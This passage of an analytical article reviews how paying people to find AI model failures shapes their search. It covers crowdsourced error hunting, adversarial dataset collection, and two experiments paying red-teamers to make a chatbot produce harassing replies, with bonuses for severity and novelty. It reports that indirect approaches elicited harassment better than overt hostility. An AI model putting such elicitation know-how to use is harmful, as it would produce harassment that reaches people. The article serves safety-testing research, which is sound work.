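Finally, they made the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the worker the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier judged correctly but with little confidence, such as a hateful page it considered 60% likely to be hateful.

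This scale gives workers a fairly weak incentive to look for confident errors. If the bonus was strictly proportional to confidence, an error at 55% confidence paid 27.5 cents. A worker who cared only about money would look for fully confident errors only if they took less than 1.8 times as long to find as errors at 55%. An organiser who thinks a confident error is worth ten low-confidence ones should pay ten times as much for it. The bonus also didn't depend on how offensive a page was.

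### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared Beat the Machine with a common quality check. They divided pages into equal bands by the classifier's score and had student interns inspect the same number from each band. This sample included more doubtful pages than a purely random one would.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the quality check | Errors among pages submitted to Beat the Machine |
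|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors from Beat the Machine were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence, while most of the errors from the quality check were near misses. This difference in severity matters more than the difference in error rates, because an organiser could raise the quality check's rate just by sampling more doubtful pages.

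The paper gives no sample sizes, so it's hard to say how precise these percentages are. They also leave out most of the workers' effort. A worker may look at 30 pages before she submits one, and only the submitted page counts.

The researchers also did not equalise costs, but the pay rates allow a rough comparison. For hate speech, finding one error took about 11 page inspections in the quality check and 3.7 in Beat the Machine. Even if every error earned the full 50 cents, Beat the Machine would be cheaper per error as long as an inspection cost more than about 7 cents. For adult content, the threshold is about 23 cents. Inspecting a web page properly could well cost that much, so the method was probably affordable, at least once the system was built.

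#### Systematic gaps or oddities

To test whether the confident errors from Beat the Machine had anything in common, the researchers trained a new classifier on only those errors. It had to tell the offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from the harmless pages that it had flagged. The new classifier did well on errors it hadn't seen in training, which suggests that the errors had features in common. It did poorly on pages from the quality check, and a classifier trained on those pages did poorly on the errors from Beat the Machine. The two methods therefore seem to have found different kinds of error.

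This is good evidence that the errors weren't just oddities, but it doesn't show how many gaps the workers found. Suppose one worker discovered a racist forum that the classifier couldn't recognise and submitted 30 pages from it. Some would go into the training data and some into the test data, and the new classifier could score well by learning to recognise the forum. Keeping all pages from the same website in either the training data or the test data would have made the test more convincing.

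The bonus rule encouraged this kind of repetition because it ignored what the same worker or others had already found. Thirty pages from the forum could earn up to $15. Beat the Machine therefore paid for confident errors whether they came from many gaps or only one.

#### Later uses

The 2015 journal version still made the reward proportional to the size of the model's error. In a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Panos Ipeirotis described, without giving results, using the idea to detect misconduct in financial institutions. Independent financial analysts, instead of crowdworkers, had to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

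Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a public challenge, open until April 2021, to find images that models confidently misclassify. Other researchers have tried to direct the search. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, for example, they asked workers to contradict simple rules that approximate a model's confident decisions.

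### Paying people to fool language models

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method to produce harder language tests. It asked workers on Mechanical Turk to write a statement about a short passage. A language model then had to decide whether the passage made the statement true, made it false or did neither. One passage reported a journalist's assassination. A worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste" to him, and the model failed to label the statement as true.

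Workers saw the probability the model assigned to each answer and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. They got a bonus if the model was wrong and other workers confirmed the right answer. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the results.

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Other workers confirmed the error | Share of apparent errors confirmed | Average time per confirmed error |
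|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 284 seconds |

A fixed bonus would have been worth 44% less per hour in the second round than in the first. Errors became slightly easier to find in the third round, possibly because it used more varied passages, including news and fiction. Nie and colleagues raised payments as the rounds got harder, and any organiser who pays per failure will need to do the same as models improve, or testers will leave or return to easier work. About half of the apparent errors in later rounds were not confirmed when checked, so paying for unchecked claims would have wasted much of the money.

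*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a public web platform and cited Beat the Machine among its predecessors. The platform began with four tasks: judging statements against a passage, answering questions, recognising positive or negative sentiment, and detecting hate speech. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples, depending on the task. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. By the time of *Dynatask* (2022), other researchers could set up their own tasks on the platform, and some used only its leaderboard and collected no data.

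Examples of this kind cost more to produce. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and checking one for *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 per example for two earlier datasets that people wrote without a model. They argue that a harder test may stay useful longer and so be worth the money.

Nie and colleagues and the two controlled studies of such data paid the same kind of bonus for any confirmed error, whatever the model's confidence. None of this work, therefore, directly compares a flat bonus with one that rises with confidence. It is quite possible that Beat the Machine would have found just as many unknown unknowns with a flat 50 cents, since workers could see the classifier's prediction and may have enjoyed finding its mistakes.

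### Wider coverage or one model's weak points

Critics of Dynabench worried that people paid to fool a model would keep exploiting the same few weaknesses. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that the resulting data may give too much weight to rare events. This is a drawback when measuring a model's average performance, but an organiser looking for neglected cases wants the extra weight, provided the rare events are varied and important.

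In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised study in which 741 people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, while others wrote ordinary questions without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Those trying to fool a model got another 15 cents for each success, so they could double their pay.

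The questions did follow the model's weak points. In a set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". In a set of the same size drawn from all attempts to fool BERT, 103 did, and among questions that succeeded, only 50 did. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about them less often, and the date questions they asked were less likely to succeed. Questions that needed numerical reasoning became more common in small samples from the BERT group, but not in those from the ELECTRA group. An organiser who collected only the successful questions would learn a lot about what confused BERT but much less about how it handled dates.

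Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on the questions. Models trained on questions written to fool another model usually did better on other adversarial tests but tended to do worse on ordinary ones. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than ten percentage points on six of them.

The study can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of seeing the model's answers, because everyone who saw the answers was also eligible for the bonus. Performance after training is also only an indirect measure of coverage, since strange questions can reveal important failures and still be poor training data.

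#### What changes when the model learns

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of questions, and the results are better with more rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which workers wrote statements about a set of ten paragraphs. One group had no model to fool, another faced the same model throughout, and a third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

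For the first four rounds, data from the group without a model produced the most accurate models. By round 20, models trained on data from the group with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than those trained on data from the group without a model, on a test that experts had written about the same paragraphs. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

Variety also depended on retraining. Wallace and colleagues scored how closely each statement resembled the most similar other statement in its dataset, with lower scores meaning more variety. The average was 41.2 without a model, 41.9 with the fixed model and 39.5 with the retrained one. On this measure, having a model to fool made the statements more varied only when the model was retrained. Workers facing the fixed model could use the same trick for 20 rounds and collect a bonus each time. Retraining made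 old tricks less likely to work, so workers had to find new ones. Both groups with a model had the same kind of bonus, so comparing them gives better evidence about incentives than a comparison with people who had no model.

The gain was limited to the ten paragraphs. On two outside tests, models trained on the three datasets performed about equally well. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial statements better value because the benefit of ordinary ones soon levelled off. The results suggest that retraining can widen coverage within an area people are already testing, but not that it leads people to areas nobody has assigned.

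Retraining can also cause a model to forget what it learned earlier. Kiela and colleagues warn of a cycle in which people exploit one weakness, the developer fixes it and an older one returns. They recommend testing each new model on data from all earlier rounds, and having people try to fool several different models at once so that the data don't depend too much on one. Nie and colleagues similarly chose a model at random from a set of closely related ones for each attempt.

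Starting material matters too. In Dynabench's sentiment task, workers who edited a sentence from a real review to fool the model produced more varied sentences than those who wrote one from scratch. This took only a small change to the instructions, and the bonus stayed the same.

#### Unfair comparisons

An organiser who uses one model's failures to compare several models can get a misleading ranking. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this mainly by filtering out easy questions automatically, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. The remaining questions were harder for every model, but rankings could change a great deal depending on which model did the filtering. In smaller experiments, two datasets that people had written to fool models were disproportionately hard for the models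 they had targeted.

The filter also kept too many questions that human raters disagreed on. Some of these are probably just bad questions, and this problem has grown as models have improved.

### When the person is wrong and the model is right

By 2025, it often took a specialist to find a factual question that leading models couldn't answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The paper lists its contributors as authors, so people gained academic credit for writing questions the models got wrong.

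The company FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and it blamed the incentives behind the exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

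A rule that accepts only questions the models are marked wrong on will select for mistakes in the official answers, even when everyone submits questions honestly. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The rule then keeps 95 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so 34% of the final set is faulty. If better models answer 98% of the sound questions correctly, only 19 sound questions remain, and 72% of the set is faulty.

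Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam for *HLE-Verified*, with help from experts and AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The defects included missing assumptions and notation errors as well as wrong answers, so not all the repaired questions had been useless. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

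Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or its official answer. A bonus that rises with confidence therefore pays most where the person is especially likely to be mistaken. Suppose a model is right in 99.9% of the cases where it is fully confident, and a judge is right in 99% of all cases. If they disagree about a randomly chosen confident case, the chance that the model is wrong is only about 9%. If two judges independently contradict the model, that chance rises to about 91%. People who search for errors will submit better cases than a random draw, but the cases with the largest bonuses still need the most careful checking.

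Confidence is also harder to use with chatbots than with the classifiers in Beat the Machine. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70% in every model they tested, so the models were usually far more confident than accurate on these questions. If a model is almost equally confident about everything, a bonus that rises with its confidence is practically a flat bonus. A request for advice may also have no single correct answer, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before considering how confident the model was.

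## Paying for findings that differ from earlier ones

The bonus in Beat the Machine did not depend on whether anyone had already found similar errors. An organiser who wants more variety can tie pay to a novelty score, so that a finding earns less the more it resembles those already collected. This avoids the need to list the neglected cases in advance. But when three economists tried it with paid red-teamers, it made them worse at eliciting harmful replies and hardly any better at finding different ones.

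### The market-design proposal

The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose AI models but leaves the details to codes of practice and technical standards. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, April 2024) proposes organising this testing by paying red-teamers rewards that rise with both the harm and the novelty of what they find. Paying more for harmful findings would draw them to dangerous failures, and paying more for novel ones would discourage them from all reporting the same failure.

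The proposal separates four roles. A developer supplies the model, an independent organiser recruits people and runs the platform, red-teamers attack the model, and validators decide how severe each output is and whether it is unwanted in the setting under test. Invented facts, for example, are fine in a novel but not in political news. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated their own success, so nobody could safely base a bonus on those ratings.

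The developer would pay for all this, as companies pay for audits of their accounts. Because red-teamers earn more when they succeed more often, a developer could save money by fixing its model before the testing. But as with audits, the developer would hire the organiser, and an organiser who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so it would be safer for a regulator to choose the organiser.

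Rehse and colleagues wanted the tests to measure how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave. A bonus rule that made red-teamers less effective would therefore also lead the regulator to conclude that the model was safer than it is.

### The two experiments

The same three economists tested the reward rule in two online experiments, one in April 2025 with 521 participants and one in July 2025 with 554. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives the full results.

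The participants were Americans on Prolific who had agreed to see harmful content. After a short test on the instructions, each held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small and now very old chatbot, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. They could choose any subject and approach. The researchers picked this model for its loose safeguards, because almost everyone might have scored near zero against a well-protected one. The median participant took a little over half an hour, and the participants sent about 30,000 messages in total.

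Software immediately scored each reply for harassment and novelty. An OpenAI moderation service rated harassment from 0 to 1. For novelty, the researchers computed an embedding of the reply and measured its distance from the nearest earlier reply by anyone in the same group. Scores ranged from close to 0 for a near copy to 1 for a completely unrelated reply. The comparison excluded replies from the current chat, so people could refine an idea within a chat without penalty.

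The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus schemes. One group saw only harassment scores, and its bonus depended on the most harassing reply in each chat. The other group saw both harassment and novelty scores, and its bonus depended on the reply with the highest product of the two. The researchers recorded novelty for everyone and used this product, novelty-weighted harassment, as their main outcome. They averaged the highest values from each person's three chats and predicted that paying for novelty would raise this average.

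#### Why there were two scales

In April, the bonus for people on novelty pay was multiplied by a score between 0 and 1, so they earned at most what the other group would have earned for the same reply, and usually much less. If they did worse, low pay could have been the reason. In July, the researchers added 1 to the score, so that it ran from 1 to 2 and novelty pay was never lower than the other group's pay for the same reply. A result that appears in both experiments is unlikely to come from the level of pay alone.

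But the new scale also changed which replies earned more. Suppose one reply scores 0.8 for harassment and 0.2 for novelty, and another scores 0.3 and 0.6. On the April scale they earn 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the milder but more unusual reply earns slightly more. On the July scale they earn 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, so the harsher reply earns twice as much.

If *h* is harassment and *n* is novelty on the original scale, the April bonus was proportional to *hn* and the July bonus to *h*(1 + *n*) = *h* + *hn*. The July group earned the full harassment bonus plus extra for novelty. Raising novelty from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the April bonus but increases the July bonus by only 17%. The experiments therefore differed in both incentive and pay: April combined a strong novelty incentive with low pay, and July combined a weak one with high pay.

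The reported averages imply that the researchers scored both experiments on the April scale. In July, a red-teamer who produced the first reply instead of the second earned twice the bonus, but her measured result was 0.16 instead of 0.18.

#### Less harassment, no more novelty

| Average over participants | April, harassment pay | April, novelty pay | July, harassment pay | July, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
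| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty pay lowered novelty-weighted harassment by 22% in April and 18% in July. Walter calls both results statistically significant, but the two-sided *p*-values are 0.050 and 0.074. The April result is compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about 44%, and the July result with anything from a tiny increase to a drop of about 38%. Combining the two experiments gives stronger evidence than either alone, with a *p*-value of about 0.01. The drop in harassment itself is clearer, at 28% in April (*p* = 0.005) and 22% in July (*p* = 0.016), while novelty barely changed.

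The loss remained when the researchers counted every reply instead of the best one in each chat. They also looked at the last 15% of replies collected, because novelty scores fall quickly at first and are steadier by then. On those replies, the novelty-pay group did 63% worse in April and 21% worse in July, though the July gap could be due to chance.

One weakness of the design is that everyone on the same pay scheme in an experiment shared one pool of earlier replies. Each experiment therefore compared one group with one other, and an early participant who used up a productive subject could have affected everyone who came later in that group.

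In their unfinished draft *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) reported that novelty pay yielded more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus than harassment pay in April, but less in July. The thesis later called the April saving an artefact. The rankings would have been the same if all the groups had produced identical replies. For each euro of bonus, a reply with a novelty of 0.37 yields 0.37 units of novelty-weighted harassment under harassment pay, 1 unit under April's novelty pay and 0.37/1.37 = 0.27 units under July's. An organiser could get the April saving by cutting the harassment bonus by 63%.

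#### How much variety the bonus bought

Paying for novelty moved people's messages further from their group's average in meaning, by about 0.3% in April and 0.2% in July. These differences are statistically clear but tiny. The model's replies were less than 1% further apart by the same measure, and that difference could be due to chance. The replies matter more for coverage, because a new question reveals no new failure if the model answers it the way it answered earlier ones.

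Novelty pay looks better when mild replies are left out. The researchers compared the groups again using only replies above a harassment score of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Novelty was 1% to 7% higher under novelty pay in all eight comparisons, and the increase was significant in seven. Novelty-weighted harassment was significantly higher in four. Walter concludes that novelty pay can coordinate people's searches if findings must reach a minimum severity, called a quality floor, before any novelty bonus applies.

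This conclusion is shaky because the bonus also affected which replies passed the threshold. Suppose that each red-teamer produces one harmful reply, with a novelty of 0.45 for the skilled half and 0.35 for the novices. The average is 0.40. If novelty pay only confuses the novices, so that half of them produce no harmful reply, the average rises to 0.417. That is a gain of 4%, although nobody has found anything new and the organiser has a quarter fewer harmful replies. A count of distinct harmful replies in each group would be more useful than their average novelty.

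#### Skill or luck

People in the top half by bonus produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment in both groups, and even among them, novelty pay did no better than harassment pay. Walter infers that recruiting skilled red-teamers matters more than designing incentives. That may well be true, but this comparison can't show it, because it sorts people by almost the same measure it then compares them on.

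If everyone had the same 20% chance of success in each chat, 51% of people would fail in all three. The top half would then account for every success purely by luck. A better test of skill would be whether people who succeeded in their first chat were more likely to succeed in their third.

### Why novelty pay failed

Walter blames mental overload, because people had to pursue two goals at once and did worse at the main one. The multitask model doesn't predict this, since in that model a reward for a second task at least improves performance on that task.

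The best evidence for overload comes from an AI model's classification of the approaches people used in each chat. Both groups used a similar mix, relying heavily on being hostile to the chatbot themselves, which worked poorly, and less on indirect approaches, which worked better. But people on novelty pay usually got less harassment out of the same approach. Overload could explain this, but the categories are broad and count a half-hearted attempt the same as a persistent one.

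Low effort is a poor explanation for the lower harassment scores, at least for July. In April, people on novelty pay sent 9% fewer messages per chat and 14% fewer words than the other group. In July they sent about as many messages and, if anything, wrote more words, yet their harassment scores were still 22% lower.

People also don't seem to have deliberately given up harassment for novelty. If a red-teamer started at the harassment-pay group's July averages and her harassment score fell from 0.241 to 0.187, her novelty score would have had to rise from 0.35 to about 0.75 for her to earn the same bonus. The novelty-pay group's average novelty score was only 0.004 higher than the harassment-pay group's.

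A more convincing rival explanation is that a single score gives people too little guidance. A red-teamer who sees a novelty of 0.2 learns that someone has already obtained a similar reply, but not which subjects are still open. Red-teamers also couldn't tell from the score which approaches worked, since average novelty was between 0.33 and 0.43 for all of them. Walter accepts that this may have contributed and suggests showing people a map of the replies collected so far or naming areas that few have explored.

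*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment on people making decisions with AI help, supports the idea that clear guidance matters. Bonuses on the cases where human effort was most useful raised accuracy on those cases but not on others. A uniform bonus led people to misdirect their effort and could lower overall accuracy. However, participants could see which cases carried a bonus, whereas red-teamers have to find the cases that would earn them one.

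Novelty pay may also have led people to abandon ideas that worked. The score did not penalise repetition within a chat, but it did penalise repeating one's own earlier chats, so a participant who found a productive idea in her first chat lost out by reusing it in the second. With only three chats, she had little time to find another. If this is the main reason for the gap between the groups, the gap should be small in the first chat and grow afterwards, whereas overload should do the most damage at the start, while the task is still unfamiliar.

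The groups also had different instructions and screens, and instructions alone can matter, as Feffer and colleagues found with AI attackers. A third group that saw the novelty score but earned nothing for it would help separate the effect of the pay from the effect of the extra information.

Overload and weak guidance both seem somewhat plausible as explanations, and the experiments don't separate them. Overloaded people need a simpler task, while poorly guided people need better information. Professional red-teamers might cope better than people recruited online for half an hour. The experiments tested only one weakly protected model and one kind of harm, which software can recognise fairly well.

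### Pay for originality in other work

Experiments on creative work have also found that paying for originality doesn't reliably produce it. In *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, Sarrazin (2026) had 160 groups of three people invent pairs of clue words to help a stranger guess a target word. The study measured originality as the distance between the embeddings of the clues and the target. Groups earned either a flat payment or a bonus based on their rank against other groups in originality, quality or number of clue pairs.

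Bonuses for originality did not increase it. Bonuses for quantity increased both the number of clue pairs and their average originality. They also produced the most pairs that were both highly original and good enough for the stranger to guess the word. Sarrazin suggests that people didn't know what would count as original but reached unusual ideas when they had to keep producing more.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's experience, where pay per conversation encouraged workers to reuse templates. The difference may be that players soon run out of obvious clues for the word "wind" and must move on to stranger ones, while workers can keep reusing a template for insults. The game also banned the most common clues. Paying for quantity is therefore more likely to widen a search if duplicates earn nothing, which again requires deciding what counts as a duplicate.

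The groups also discarded some of their more original ideas. Average originality fell from 61.8 for the first ideas to 60.8 after feedback and 59.4 for the pairs they finally chose, and bonuses for originality didn't prevent this. Red-teams that discuss their findings and report only the best could also lose unusual ones, so an organiser should probably collect all their findings.

The earlier studies that Sarrazin reviews had mixed results. Laske and colleagues found in 2024 that people paid for every idea came up with at least as many innovative ones as people whose pay was adjusted for quality or originality. In a small 2008 experiment, Kachelmeier and colleagues found that people rewarded for both quantity and creativity produced less than people rewarded for quantity alone, and their work was no more creative. Erat and Gneezy found in 2016 that incentives increased effort but not creativity.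 The tasks were puzzles and drawings, so these results are weak evidence about red-teaming, but they show that the 2025 failure was not an isolated result.

#### Writing with AI help

Paying for originality worked better in Jo and Raghavan (2026), *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In two preregistered trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half had an AI assistant. Some participants earned bonuses only if their text was among the most original, and others earned bonuses for meeting a standard of technical quality.

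Among people with the assistant, originality pay made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories were also more varied on most measures, but not significantly. Among people without the assistant, originality pay made no clear difference to the stories and made the pitches more varied on only three of the seven measures. Technical quality was modestly lower under originality pay.

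People who used the assistant could be more original in an obvious way, by moving away from its drafts. In the pitch trial, the median writer took 67% of her short phrases from the AI when paid for originality and 87% when paid for quality. Red-teamers in the 2025 experiments had no such drafts to move away from. The writers also had only one text to improve and no on-screen score that changed after every message.

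The trials don't isolate the effect of pay, because the originality instructions described a competition with thousands of entries while the quality instructions described a writing class. Jo and Raghavan compared texts with equal quality scores and found that those from the originality group were often still more varied. They treat this comparison as descriptive because the incentives also affected quality. The same caution applies to the harassment thresholds.

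AI drafts made people's writing more alike even when they were paid to be original, which may be the most useful result for an organiser. Red-teamers who use a chatbot to draft their attacks may end up with similar ones, and a novelty bonus is likely to reverse only part of that.

### Quality floors

Walter recommends setting a quality floor before offering any novelty bonus. With a floor of 0.5 on the harassment score, the reply that scored 0.3 for harassment and 0.6 for novelty would earn no novelty bonus. The reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and 0.2 for novelty would qualify.

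Multiplying the two scores already limits the reward for harmless replies. One with a harassment score of 0.02 and a novelty score of 0.9 earns only 0.018. The floor matters more for mildly harmful replies, which could earn as much as severe ones on the April scale. The floor also simplifies the task, because a red-teamer can first aim for a serious failure and then think about novelty.

Nobody has tested this on red-teamers. Leaving weak replies out of an analysis is different from telling people in advance that weak replies won't earn the bonus. The best replies in the experiments had an average harassment score of about 0.2, so a floor of 0.5 would probably have left most chats without a bonus, and novices might have given up.

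An organiser can soften this by paying an hourly wage and an ordinary severity bonus, then adding novelty pay only for replies that meet a minimum severity. Suppose a reply with a severity of *h* earns £10 × *h*, plus £5 × *n* for a novelty of *n* if *h* is at least 0.5. A reply with severity 0.8 and novelty 0.2 earns £9, one with severity 0.3 and novelty 0.6 earns £3, and one with severity 0.6 and novelty 0.7 earns £9.50. An unusual failure can then earn slightly more than a harsher but familiar one, but only if it is also serious.

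With any fixed threshold, a small scoring error can change the payment a lot. Under this rule, a reply with a novelty of 0.8 earns £4.90 if its severity is 0.49 and £9.10 if it is 0.51. People will also learn to aim just above the threshold. The more serious danger for coverage is that an automatic scorer may fail to recognise a neglected kind of harm. People would then miss the bonus for exactly the findings the organiser wanted, so they should be able to ask a human validator for a second opinion.

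### Exploring before exploiting

Walter also suggests pursuing the two goals in turn, with red-teamers first searching widely for promising areas and then concentrating on producing serious failures there. This fits Ederer and Manso's finding, which Sarrazin cites, that people explore more when they are paid for later success and not penalized for early failure.

For example, a red-teamer with ten hours of testing could spend the first three on at least six unfamiliar subjects, earning an hourly wage whether or not she found anything. The organiser would then pick the two most promising subjects, and the red-teamer would earn a severity bonus for testing them in the other seven hours. She would never have to balance two scores, and an idea that worked in the first hour would still be worth using in the fifth.

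The harassment-pay group's results are somewhat encouraging, since people did better when they could concentrate on harm. But a plan like this needs sessions longer than half an hour, and someone has to check that the early attempts are serious. If the first phase pays a novelty bonus with no harm requirement, people could easily earn it by typing nonsense, which is very different from everything else. Testers may also drop a subject too early. If a serious attempt on a subject with a real weakness succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts will miss the weakness 60% of the time.

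### Gaming the novelty score

Requiring findings to be harmful stops people from earning money for nonsense, but they can still submit the same weakness in many forms. To illustrate novelty, Walter contrasts an insult written as a tweet with one written as a chant or a slogan. If both result from the same gap in the model's training, the developer pays twice for one discovery.

People can game the bonus this way without being dishonest, because following the score naturally leads them to change the subject or format and keep the method. An organiser can counter this by having validators group findings by probable cause and paying the full novelty bonus once per group. The 2024 proposal included human validators, but the experiments replaced them with software so that people could see their scores instantly. As a compromise, an organiser could show a provisional score at once and settle the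 bonus after a person has checked the finding.

People can also game the timing of their replies. The distance to the nearest earlier reply can only shrink as the pool grows, so submitting the same reply sooner earns at least as much. This gives people a reason to rush in with obvious attacks before others do. Scoring every reply at the end against the full collection would remove this advantage, but a later copy could then wipe out the bonus of the person who found the failure first. Comparing every reply with the same fixed set of known failures would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't discourage two people from finding the same new failure, so the organiser would still need a rule for duplicates.

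The choice of embedding also matters. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, whether originality pay seemed to work often depended on which of the seven measures was used. An organiser who relies on one measure may reward quirks of style that the others ignore, and regular red-teamers will discover them. Averaging several measures makes the score harder to exploit. Sarrazin also had a person confirm that each final clue pair was meaningfully connected to the target word, because two random words would otherwise have looked highly original.

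## Setting bonuses by predicting how people will respond

Novelty pay suits an organiser who can't list the neglected cases in advance. An organiser with a list can attach a bonus to each neglected type, but must then decide how large to make each one. Testers may keep to their habits if the bonuses are too small, or stop testing the areas they used to cover if the bonuses are too large. One solution is to measure how testers respond to bonuses and use the results to set the next ones.

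The best-documented attempt comes from birdwatching. Volunteers send eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists of the birds they see, mostly from places near towns. In 2015, in two counties of New York State, eBird started Avicaching, a game that gave birdwatchers points for visiting places with no earlier records. Xue, Davies and colleagues set the points using a method they explain in *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration* (2016).

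Avicaching is a leader-follower game. eBird announces the points for each place, and each birdwatcher then picks the places that suit her best given those points. This puts one optimisation problem inside another, because eBird picks the points that produce the best coverage given how birdwatchers will respond. eBird knows its own goal but has to infer the birdwatchers' preferences from their behaviour.

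eBird's goal was even coverage. If *y*ᵢ is the share of all effort that goes to place *i*, and there are *n* places, unevenness is

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − 1/*n*|

This measure is the average gap between a place's share and an equal share. Xue and colleagues also use a version that squares the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones.

### An example with three failure types

Suppose red-teamers devote 70% of their tests to insults, 20% to scams and 10% to malicious code, and the organiser wants an equal split. A simple model of their response multiplies each share by exp(*w* × bonus), where *w* measures responsiveness, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. Each extra dollar of bonus multiplies a type's share, relative to a type without a bonus, by 2.7 if *w* is 1 but by only 1.35 if *w* is 0.3.

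The organiser offers nothing extra for a test on insults, $1 for one on scams and $2 for one on malicious code. With *w* = 1, the three numbers become 70, 20 × 2.72 = 54 and 10 × 7.39 = 74. They add up to 198, so the shares are about 35%, 27% and 37%. If *w* is 0.3 instead, the same bonuses produce shares of about 61%, 23% and 16%, and malicious code gets less than half the tests the organiser expected.

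An even split requires a bonus of ln(3.5)/*w* for scams and ln(7)/*w* for malicious code, or $4.18 and $6.49 when *w* = 0.3. The table also shows what happens if the organiser pays these amounts to people whose *w* is actually 1.

| Bonuses for insults, scams and malicious code | Actual *w* | Insults | Scams | Malicious code | Average gap from an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 70% | 20% | 10% | 24 points |
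| $0, $1, $2 | 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% | 4 points |
| $0, $1, $2 | 0.3 | 61% | 23% | 16% | 18 points |
| $0, $4.18, $6.49 | 0.3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| $0, $4.18, $6.49 | 1 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 33 points |

Underestimating how strongly people respond to bonuses can therefore be worse than offering none. The organiser would also pay an average of about $6.05 in bonuses per test, rather than the expected $3.56.

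The organiser has to set all the bonuses together, because a bonus for one type also changes the shares of the others. If the organiser offers $2 for malicious code and nothing for the other types, and *w* is 1, the shares become 43%, 12% for scams and 45% for malicious code. Scams were already under-tested, and they lose two-fifths of their share.

A trial round can be used to estimate *w*, but the estimate will be poor if the round is small. Suppose people run 61 tests on insults, 23 on scams and 16 on malicious code, with bonuses of $0, $1 and $2. The best estimate of *w* is about 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.56, so the right bonus for malicious code could be anything from about $3.50 to almost $50. Ten times as many tests would narrow the bonus range to $5 to $9, assuming the tests are independent and the organiser knows the usual shares exactly.

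### Learning from past habits

Xue and colleagues needed a more detailed model because they had 116 places to consider, and birdwatchers care how far they have to travel. The model starts from how each birdwatcher divided her visits at the same time of year before the game. For newcomers, it uses the average of everyone else. It then predicts what share of a birdwatcher's effort at each place will move to each of the others. If she spent half her effort at a lake, and the model predicts that a fifth of that will move to a nearby farm, the farm gains 10% of her total effort.

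In symbols, her new shares are *y* = *Px*, where *x* is the list of her old shares and *P* is a table of these movements. The fraction that moves from place *v* to place *u* is

*p*ᵤᵥ = exp(*s*ᵤᵥ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖᵥ)

Here *s*ᵤᵥ measures how attractive *u* is to someone who usually goes to *v*. It combines the points on offer, the distance, the number of species she can expect to see, the place's past popularity and the type of landscape, with an extra term that favours staying at *v*. The three-type example keeps only the reward and the old shares.

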